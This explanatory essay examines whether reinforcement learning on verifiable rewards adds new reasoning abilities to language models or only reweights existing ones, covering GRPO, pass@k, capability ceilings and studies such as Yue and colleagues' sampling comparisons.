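# Do gains from longer reinforcement learning show that language models have no fixed capability ceiling?

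## Reinforcement learning, training compute and the idea of a ceiling

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Developers then train it further, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL for short). The model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The method suits mathematics problems with known results and coding tasks with unit tests because no human has to grade the answers.

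RL does raise scores. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an early report from the developer DeepSeek, RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. Developers have since used far more compute for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3.

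Whether more RL compute keeps improving a model depends on whether there is a ceiling, meaning a pass rate that the model cannot exceed with more training of the same kind. Researchers use the word for several quantities, including the level that a fitted learning curve approaches and the share of problems that the model could solve, given many tries, before RL began. One influential view is that pretraining fixes the ceiling before RL starts.

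### One step of RL

At the start of each step, the current model writes several answers to each problem in a batch. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random from its own probabilities. Each answer, together with the reasoning that precedes it, is called a rollout. A checking program then gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

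The update comes next, and here most published work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trained a second model of roughly the same size to estimate how well an answer ought to score. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO as a cheaper substitute that takes the average reward of the group of rollouts on the same problem as the yardstick. Each rollout receives a number called its advantage:

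advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes 16 rollouts on a problem and 4 are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers that of tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability. Many recipes also add a penalty (the KL term) that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, typically the model before RL.

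If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage is √15, or about 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule that a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the number of wrong rollouts divided by the number of correct ones, so GRPO gives more weight to rarer successes. The paper also points out that a rollout that reached the right answer by luck gets the same large weight as one that reached it by reasoning. Some recipes leave out the division by the standard deviation, and Khatri and colleagues found similar results with and without it.

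If all 16 rollouts fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives this from the fact that advantages within a group always sum to zero, so GRPO can learn only from groups with mixed results. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the KL term still acts when all the results are the same, but it can then only pull the model back towards the reference copy.

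Groups of rollouts that are all correct or all wrong waste compute. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a case with a fixed budget of 8 rollouts per problem. The hard problem yields no correct rollouts, so the compute used on it is wasted, while 2 to 4 rollouts on an easier problem would already have produced both right and wrong answers. Khatri and colleagues therefore drop uniform groups from the update and permanently remove from training any problem the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

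A problem that produces no update now may still produce one later, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem and an update on one also changes its behaviour on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified model, a preference for one solution strategy learned on the training problems carries over to a new problem to the extent that the model represents the new problem as similar to them. This can hurt performance if the new problem needs a strategy that the training problems did not reward.

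### How researchers count RL compute

The step is the simplest unit but the least comparable across papers. Khatri and colleagues sample 16 rollouts on each of 48 problems per step in their standard setup, or 768 in total, while Cheng and colleagues sample 16 on each of 512 problems, or 8,192. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, use up to 512 rollouts per problem. Some recipes use each round of sampling for one parameter update, others for as many as eight. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, the training program stores rollouts with nonzero advantage and updates only once it has enough of them, so the number of rollouts sampled per update varies over the run.

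Counting rollouts removes some of this trouble, but rollouts differ in length. *DeepSeekMath* capped them at 1,024 tokens. Cheng and colleagues allow 16,384.

GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) measure what a developer pays for, and the number a run takes depends on the model, the chip and the software. Khatri and colleagues used Nvidia GB200 processors for their 100,000 GPU-hour run, whereas R1-Zero's 100,000 hours were on H800s, an older generation, so the two runs involved different amounts of arithmetic. The work done per hour can also vary on the same chip. Liu and colleagues found that sampling hundreds of rollouts per problem kept their processors busier and nearly doubled throughput.

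Model size makes the largest difference to the compute used per step. Khatri and colleagues report that ProRL, an earlier project on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, used about 16,000 GPU-hours for about 2,000 steps, or 8 GPU-hours per step. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 160 GPU-hours for 2,000 steps on a chess model with 50 million parameters, or 0.08 per step, a hundredth as much. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had about 3.5 times as many steps as ProRL and used about 6 times as many GPU-hours.

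For this reason, Shen and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic operations that training requires. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. FLOPs leave out differences in hardware and idle time, so, as Shen and colleagues note, runs with equal FLOPs can take different amounts of time. Converting one of these units into another requires the model size, rollout lengths, batch size and chip. A claim that one run went "further" than another is safe only within a single study or where the gap is very wide.

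### pass@1 and pass@k

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Because a single attempt is noisy, researchers often sample several and take the mean. Khatri and colleagues sample 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps and plot the average pass rate, which is still an estimate of pass@1.

pass@k is a different quantity: the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1−p)^k, so

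pass@k for that problem = 1 − (1−p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in k = 256 attempts. With p = 0.0001, the chance is about 2.5%. Both problems look like failures on an ordinary test, but a score over 256 attempts separates them sharply.

For a single problem, a higher p always means a higher pass@k, but a higher average pass@1 over a benchmark does not guarantee a higher average pass@k. For example, if a model solves the two problems in a benchmark with probabilities 0.3 and 0.01, its pass@1 is 15.5% and its pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 nearly triples to 45%, while pass@256 drops to 50%. A model can therefore become much more reliable on a single attempt and still solve fewer distinct problems over many attempts.

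The same formula, with k set to the group size, gives the chance that a training group contains at least one correct answer to learn from. At p = 0.01, a group of 16 rollouts contains one about 15% of the time. At p = 0.0001, that happens about once in 625 visits to the problem. With 512 rollouts, the chances rise to about 99% and 5%. The group size, which the experimenter chooses, therefore partly determines how much of a model's rare competence RL can find.

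### Two readings of the gains

Nobody disputes that RL raises pass@1. The disagreement is over where the extra correct answers come from.

On the reweighting account, RL changes how often a model uses the ways of answering it already has but adds no new ones. The best-known statement of this account is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They hold that the reasoning abilities of RL-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model", meaning the pretrained model before any RL. Their main evidence is that the base model catches up with the RL-trained one when both get enough attempts. Their claim is about current RL methods, and they name continued scaling among the things that might let RL add new reasoning patterns. They think distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one,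 already adds them.

*The persona selection model*, a long post from the AI developer Anthropic, presents a related idea, with characters in place of the reasoning paths that Yue and colleagues describe. It starts from the observation that a model trained to predict text must learn to imitate the people and characters who appear in it, so pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over personas. Each answer rewarded in later training then acts as evidence, raising the weight of the personas that would probably have given it and lowering the weight of the rest. If this applies to RL on mathematics, the model already contains personas who are good at mathematics and others who are careless, and a checking program that rewards correct answers shifts weight towards the competent ones. Gains would stop once the model always answered as the persona best at mathematics.

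The post itself leaves room for new capabilities. It gives the example of the special syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools, which no character in the pretraining text could have known. Most of its evidence concerns personality and values, and little of it concerns problem-solving skill. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of the post, also says that the company is less confident that the picture will hold for models with longer and more intensive training after pretraining, such as long RL runs. So the persona version gives the reweighting account a plausible mechanism but rather little support on the question of a capability ceiling.

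The opposing view is that RL builds abilities that the model lacked when RL began. Liu and colleagues write that with enough exploration RL "can reliably acquire new knowledge without forgetting the old". They compare RL to the decades of attempts on the four colour theorem, and argue that some of its apparent limits come from sampling too few rollouts. Shen and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which RL combines pretrained skills into new ones, and work by Sun and colleagues that finds sudden breakthroughs on some problems and failure on others.

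The two sides disagree less than their headline claims suggest. A language model gives every possible string of tokens a probability above zero, so in a trivial sense it can already produce every solution. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct answer given an astronomically large number of samples, and they base their argument on realistic budgets of 128 or 1,024 samples. Liu and colleagues prove a result about the total probability of correct tokens, all of which the model could in principle have produced from the start. The two sides still disagree about how rare a solution must be before raising its probability counts as creating a new capability.

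Solutions with many steps show why this is hard to settle. Suppose a proof needs ten moves in a row, and the starting model makes each one 30% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 samples would almost certainly miss it. If RL raises the rate for each move to 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. That change can be described either as tripling the rate of moves the model already made or as adding an ability to complete the proof that was, for practical purposes, absent.

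The answer affects where developers should put their compute. Shen and colleagues argue that more should go into pretraining if RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, and into RL if it can discover new ones. The answer also affects whether tests of a model before RL can reveal what it will do afterwards. Under the reweighting account they can in principle, because heavy sampling of the starting model would turn up anything that RL could later make common. Even then, it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that has a probability of 0.0001 per attempt. If RL builds new abilities, failing to find a behaviour before RL doesn't rule it out afterwards.

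## What reweighting alone predicts for a learning curve

If reinforcement learning only reweights solutions the model already has, the model's pass rate must stop rising at some point. The level at which it stops depends on how finely training can choose among those solutions, so the ceilings that researchers describe need separate definitions.

### Three ceilings

The best-mode ceiling is the pass rate a model would have if it always answered in its best existing mode. This assumes that training adjusts a single preference shared by all problems. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. Algebra always solves problems 1 to 6, listing every case always solves problems 5 to 8, and neither solves 9 or 10. The best mode, algebra, scores 60%, and moving weight between the two modes by the same amount on every problem cannot raise the score above 60%.

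Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, give this ceiling a theoretical basis. They treat an answer as two choices, first a reasoning pattern and then a final answer given that pattern, and assume that each pattern's success rate stays fixed during training. Under this assumption, training converges on the most successful pattern, and the model's final accuracy equals that pattern's success rate. To check the assumption, they had models continue from partial answers typical of each pattern and measured how often the models finished correctly. RL moved the models towards the more successful patterns, while success rates within patterns "sometimes" stayed about the same, most clearly on a number puzzle called Countdown. If RL also makes a model better at carrying out its best pattern, the ceiling rises during training.

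The sampling ceiling is the share of problems that the starting model solves within a stated large number of samples. It applies if reweighting can favour the right solution separately on each problem. In the ten-problem example it is 80%, because a model with enough attempts will try both algebra and case-listing on every problem. The gap between the sampling ceiling and the best-mode ceiling widens further when a mode solves a problem only some of the time. If algebra solves a problem 70% of the time, that problem counts as 0.7 of a problem in the best-mode ceiling and as solved in the sampling ceiling.

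The best-mode ceiling is therefore the stricter of the two, as long as the sampling budget is large enough for the best mode to appear. A 70% pass rate on the ten problems after RL would refute the idea that training picks one mode for everything, but it would still be compatible with reweighting individual solutions.

A language model gives every text some nonzero probability, so a sampling ceiling is meaningful only for a stated number of samples. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls a question accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a chosen threshold. Cheng and colleagues calculate that even a model with no correct answers in 1,024 attempts could have a success probability of up to about 0.29%, at 95% confidence.

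The fitted asymptote is the pass rate that a curve fitted to one training run approaches as compute grows without limit, as in the S-shaped law that Khatri and colleagues use. It is specific to one recipe and one starting model, and it can lie above or below the other two ceilings. It can also depend on choices unrelated to the model. When Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to one run's scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the asymptote was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% in steps. They warn against reading such values as long-run ceilings.

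### A model with two modes

An invented example shows the learning curve that pure selection produces. A model answers every problem in one of two modes. The better mode passes 70% of the time and the other 20%, and training cannot change either rate. The model uses the better mode with probability w, which starts at 0.01, so its pass rate, 0.2 + 0.5w, starts at 20.5%. The best-mode ceiling is 70%.

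Let the model set w through one adjustable score, a logit, which a softmax function converts into a probability. Plain policy gradient, the basic method behind GRPO, raises the logit in proportion to how much the pass rate would improve, which works out as 0.5·w(1−w). The change in the logit then moves w by a further factor of w(1−w). Together:

dw/dt = 0.5 · w²(1−w)²

Here t is training time in arbitrary units. When w is near zero, the model rarely tries the better mode, so it has few successes to learn from, and each one changes w only slightly. Progress also slows when w is near 1, because the model rarely tries the worse mode and the two modes again rarely compete. Cheng and colleagues derive the same squared form from a larger model with many strategies.

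The last column of the table uses an alternative rule, dw/dt = 0.5·w(1−w), under which training multiplies the odds of the better mode by a constant factor in each unit of time.

| Weight on the better mode | Pass rate | Time since the previous row, plain policy gradient | Time since the previous row, growth proportional to w(1−w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20.5% | start | start |
| 0.5 | 45% | 216 | 9.2 |
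| 0.9 | 65% | 27 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 69.5% | 190 | 4.8 |

Both rules end at 70%, but the plain run is easy to misread before it gets there. Raising w from 0.01 to 0.02 takes nearly half of its first 216 units and lifts the pass rate only from 20.5% to 21%, so anyone who stopped there would report a plateau. Later, moving w from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about 1,800 more units and adds less than half a point. The pass rate is thus still rising slowly after 2,000 units, although the model has learned only which of its two modes to use. Pure selection can therefore produce both a long flat stretch followed by a rise and a long slow tail.

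Theorists have found this behaviour in bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly among fixed options. In a three-option example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), softmax policy gradient started from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% and came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. With the first two probabilities swapped, it moved towards an inferior option and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. That work used exact gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the method also converges with sampled gradients, and finds the same plateaus and sensitivity to the starting point.

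Changing the update rule can remove much of the delay. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each update by both the chosen action's advantage and how surprising the action was. In a limiting case of their method, the bound on the time to escape a bad start grows with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. The method still converges to the same best policy, and the final stage of convergence is as slow as before. In bandits, a better method can therefore greatly change the shape of a learning curve without changing its endpoint.

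With more than two patterns, the learning curve can also stall partway. Chen and colleagues analyse a model whose second-best pattern scores above the model's current average. Training can strengthen that pattern first, and it then holds back the best one. They call this the entanglement stage, and their estimate of its length grows extremely fast as the best pattern's starting share shrinks. The pass rate could stay near the second-best pattern's level for most of a run and then climb again without any new pattern.

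The recipe's KL term can also create a plateau. Chen and colleagues show that, with a penalty of strength β, the best trade-off multiplies each pattern's starting weight by exp(success rate/β), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the two-mode example, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better mode by about 148. This raises w from 0.01 to about 0.6, and the pass rate levels off at 50%. At a β of 0.001, which Chen and colleagues give as typical, the penalty barely matters and the pass rate rises to 70%. A curve fitted to the heavily penalised run would have an asymptote 20 points below the best-mode ceiling.

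*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) models the whole reward curve, with its slow start, rise and plateau, as a system settling to a fixed point. It assumes that expected reward alone summarises the model's state. The resulting curve accounts for at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models. The paper treats whether RL adds abilities as a separate question from the path the reward takes, which seems right because the same curve could arise with or without new abilities.

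### Many problems with different starting chances

The two-mode example flattens out on a logarithmic compute axis, but some published curves are log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Reweighting can also produce this shape when problems differ in difficulty.

Consider a large set of invented problems, each with one correct solution, where every other answer fails. The starting model finds each correct solution with a probability between 0.1 and 0.000001. These probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each of the five tenfold ranges holds a fifth of the problems. Training raises the probability of each correct solution separately. The growth law is the same as before without the 0.5, because the gap in pass rate between a right and a wrong solution is now 1.

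| Starting success probability | Time to reach 50%, plain policy gradient | Time to reach 50%, growth proportional to w(1−w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 9.2 |
| 0.00001 | 100,022 | 11.5 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 13.8 |

Under plain policy gradient, the waiting time is roughly proportional to 1/w. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore unlocks about another fifth of the problems, so the pass rate rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. After about a million units, no problems are left to unlock and the pass rate stops rising. A researcher who saw only the first four tenfold increases could not tell that the plateau was coming.

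The straight line depends on both the spread of difficulties and the 1/w wait. With growth proportional to w(1−w), the same problems unlock at equal intervals of ordinary time, and the whole set takes about 6 times as long as its easiest members, compared with roughly 75,000 times under plain policy gradient. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight by dividing by the standard deviation. With groups of 16, this speeds up the early growth of a very rare solution about fourfold, but the wait still scales as 1/w. Practical optimisers also rescale their updates, so real runs may not follow either column closely.

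Real difficulties are spread somewhat less evenly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, estimated single-attempt success rates for the Pythia family of language models on 128 problems from the MATH set. The rates had a long tail of very small values, in which the share of problems with a success probability below p shrinks as a power of p. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) calculates that, with such a tail, the share of problems still unsolved after k repeated attempts falls as a power of k. With the same tail, the curve in the training example bends gently. If the power were 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute would halve the share of problems still locked.

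A problem that the starting model solves with probability w takes about 1/w units of training to unlock, so the problems unlocked after t units are mostly those with a starting probability above 1/t. The starting model would solve roughly the same problems if given t samples. If RL only amplified each problem's existing solutions, the trained model's pass@1 curve over compute would therefore resemble the starting model's pass@k curve over k.

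The example leaves out transfer between problems, which in practice must account for much of the improvement. Cheng and colleagues trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, with 512 problems per step for 200 steps, so each problem came up about twice and received about 34 rollouts. A solution with a probability of 0.0001 would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing in 34 rollouts. Gains on problems that hard would have to come mostly from preferences learned on easier ones. Those preferences could shorten the wait well below 1/w, or lengthen it if they are wrong for the problem.

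### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Reweighting alone can produce a flat start, a steady log-linear rise, a stall and a long tail, so the shape of a learning curve is weak evidence for or against a fixed capability ceiling. Comparing the trained model with the starting model is more informative.

A pass rate above the starting model's sampling ceiling would be evidence against reweighting, and stronger evidence if the ceiling was measured with more samples. In the example with spread-out probabilities, the starting model solves about 45% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Training adds no solution that the model lacked, yet the pass rate exceeds 45% well before 10,000 units of training, when it is about 60%. Exceeding a ceiling measured with 1,024 samples therefore refutes only the claim that RL amplifies just the solutions common enough to appear in 1,024 samples.

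A case from Cheng and colleagues has the same ambiguity. On one problem from BoxNet, a planning task about moving boxes to targets, their starting model from the Gemma family gave no correct answers in 1,024 attempts. After RL it gave 749. The earlier bound of 0.29% implies that RL probably raised the success rate at least 250-fold. RL may have taught the model to plan an intermediate move for a box, or it may have amplified a plan that the starting model would have produced once in 2,000 attempts. Sampling the starting model more heavily would help to decide. Such sampling has sometimes given a clear answer on other problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right after it. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

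A sensible minimum number of attempts for the starting model on a problem is the number of rollouts that training drew on it, since RL cannot directly amplify a solution that never appeared. If the starting model fails in many times that number of attempts, the later success must have come from training on other problems. That training could have produced a new strategy or a preference for an existing one that transferred to this problem.

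Researchers can also compare pass@k at large k before and after training. If RL selects one mode for everything, pass@k should tend to fall, because the model stops using modes that were the only way to solve some problems. In the ten-problem example it falls from 80% to 60%. A rise in large-k pass@k therefore counts against global mode selection, but not by itself against finer reweighting, which Cheng and colleagues prove can move pass@k in either direction at a fixed k. Whether the starting model catches up as k grows is more informative. In the spread-out example it matches the trained model's 60% after about 5,600 attempts. If it still lagged at budgets far beyond the rollouts used in training, amplification would be a strained explanation.

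Such comparisons need many problems as well as many samples. Cheng and colleagues tested a Qwen model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They found that RL added two problems to the set the model solved within 1,024 attempts, and one of the two counted as solved because of a single correct answer. Wu and colleagues also count the problems gained and lost separately, because the total can stay the same when some are gained and others lost.

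A ceiling that moves when only the training method changes cannot be a property of the starting model. We can therefore test a fitted asymptote directly by changing the training method and checking whether the plateau moves, and some plateaus do. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, restarting a run from an apparent plateau with a constant learning rate raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% over 2,000 further steps. The test has to compare plateaus, because two methods given equal compute may differ only in how fast they learn, as in the bandit results of Mei and Osband.

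A higher plateau shows that RL did more than reweight only if it also passes the sampling ceiling, and it matters which change to training raised it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems near the limit of what the starting model can solve and gives it a little guidance from a teacher model on some of them, so that groups of attempts that would all have failed contain some successes. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL did. Because the teacher supplies reasoning from outside, the gain shows that the ceiling can move but not that RL alone moved it. Changing only the group size, the learning rate or the KL penalty adds no outside solutions, so any rise past a heavily sampled ceiling would be stronger evidence that RL itself caused it.

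## Sampling the starting model many times: the evidence for a ceiling

In the best-known attempt to measure a sampling ceiling, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL, giving each version the same large number of attempts at the same problems.

Most of the pairs were for mathematics, where the starting models were pretrained models with no fine-tuning, namely LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, an open project that trained them with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training problems and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, for the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. For programming and problems with images, they started from models that developers had already fine-tuned.

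Each model wrote 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics sets and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another competition. Starting and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at the same temperature of 0.6. (Temperature controls randomness, and values below 1 favour the likelier tokens.)

### The pass@k crossing

With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the trained models lost an initial lead of nearly 30%. The programming and image results followed the same pattern.

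RL pushed success rates on individual problems towards 0% or 100%. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B had more Minerva problems that it solved nearly every time and more that it never solved, but fewer that it solved 10% or 20% of the time.

Yue and colleagues also tracked one run throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and held out another 821. Each step used 128 problems, with 8 rollouts per problem.

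| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose 15 points in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than 1 point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. By then the model had trained on each training problem about 29 times, and its score on those problems was still rising quickly. Most of the drop in pass@256 therefore came while the model was fitting a small problem set more and more closely.

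That makes the run a poor guide to longer training on more varied problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RL first exploits what already works, which may narrow the range of problems the model can solve, and then, with prolonged training, explores and widens that range. The table shows no sign of this second stage, but a run of 450 steps on 2,000 problems could easily have ended before reaching it. The paper leaves open where the ceiling of that later exploration lies.

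### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

The crossing would mean little if the starting models had been guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce a correct answer to about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects to large-k scores on numerical problems for this reason and proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. Guessing scores poorly on this measure as τ rises. However, a high τ also excludes the problems in dispute, those that a model solves rarely but properly.

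Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the answers themselves. They took the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, those with a success rate above 0 but below 5%. The starting model solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer rested on correct reasoning. The trained model reasoned correctly at least once on 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally get right without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The two models' curves still crossed. The starting model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems and reasoned soundly at least once on five of the six clear cases, compared with four of six for the trained model.

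These samples are small, especially for AIME. The programming results answer the objection better, because the starting models overtook the trained ones there too, and a program that passes every unit test is very hard to write by luck.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach a different result by also checking the reasoning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of reasoning are correct. Because there were too many answers to read by hand, they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge and confirmed its reliability with manual checks. On this metric the crossing disappeared, and DAPO-32B stayed ahead of its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, at every K up to 1,024.

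This is a serious challenge to the claim that the starting model already solves everything the trained one does, but it depends on the judge being right about rare cases. At K = 1,024, wrongly accepting one bad solution in a thousand would create many false successes. The judge might also reject valid but untidy solutions, which would lower the score of a pretrained model that has never learned to set out its work. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found at least one sound solution by the starting model for nearly every problem they examined, but they covered only about 30 problems and did not report how many of the other correct answers rested on bad reasoning.

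Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a reward for the final answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β and the group of rollouts is large, then on average

advantage of a sound rollout = (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

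advantage of an unsound rollout = −c(α − β)/σ

With c = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a sound rollout gets about +1.9 and an unsound one about −0.2, so training shifts weight towards sound reasoning even though the checking program does not check the reasoning. If c is zero, there are no sound rollouts to strengthen. The theorem therefore describes a useful form of reweighting, but it gives no reason to think that RL produces reasoning that the starting model lacked.

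### From a crossing to a ceiling

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths already existed in the starting models. The crossing alone can't establish this, because a model that solves fewer problems in total may still solve some new ones. So they compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

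Tests like these leave few problems on which a model could show new abilities. The AIME model could have gained at most seven problems. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Qwen2.5-7B solves 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts, leaving only 19 unsolved.

A better test uses tasks that the starting model almost never solves. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports such a test for a model that reads images and finds paths through mazes. On mazes that needed at least five steps or two turns, the starting model had no successes in up to 512 attempts. After RL, the model solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. The paper concludes that the starting model could not produce a valid solution in any number of attempts, but the data don't establish this, because zero successes in 512 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6% on a given maze, at 95% confidence.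 Even so, RL must have raised the rate many times over, and a merely unreliable starting model would have solved some of the mazes.

For the second piece of evidence, Yue and colleagues examined the text of the answers. They collected 16 answers from the starting model and 16 from the trained model to each of two AIME 2024 problems, then measured every answer's perplexity under the starting model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the perplexity range of the starting model's own answers, so the starting model seemed quite likely to have written them.

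Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide the steps that matter. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains five decisive tokens to which the starting model gives a probability of 0.001 each, and the rest is routine. Those five raise the perplexity by only about 3.5%, but the chance that the starting model would sample all five is one in a thousand trillion. Low perplexity shows that the trained model's writing resembles the starting model's. Two problems are also a very small sample.

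Yue and colleagues also explain why RL might stay within the starting model's reach. There are so many possible texts that a model can find rewards only because pretraining has already made sensible answers more likely. Answers that the pretrained model is very unlikely to give are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so training reinforces what was already likely.

This is convincing for a single update but weaker over many, because the model draws each new batch of rollouts from its current probabilities, which may have moved far from the starting ones. An approach too rare to appear at step 1 can appear at step 500 if training has made its individual moves more common. Whether this happens in practice depends on how long training continues and how varied the rollouts remain, and the runs in this study were too short to settle the question.

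### Getting RL's gains without RL

If RL mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, sampling the starting model differently should produce some of the same gains. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without any training, checking program or extra data.

Their method aims to sample from what they call the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. They set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model can write only three two-token answers: AB with probability 40%, and BA and BB with 30% each. The power distribution gives AB about 61%. Applying the same exponent through temperature sharpens the first choice, where B leads A by 60% to 40%, so the model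 starts with B 84% of the time and AB falls to 16%.

Exact sampling from the power distribution would require summing over every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it by writing the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the procedure repeats the following step ten times. It picks a random earlier point, rewrites the text from there, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the model compared with the old one. This generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The GRPO models in the comparison were trained on MATH problems, and the scores below are for single answers on MATH500.

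| Starting model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

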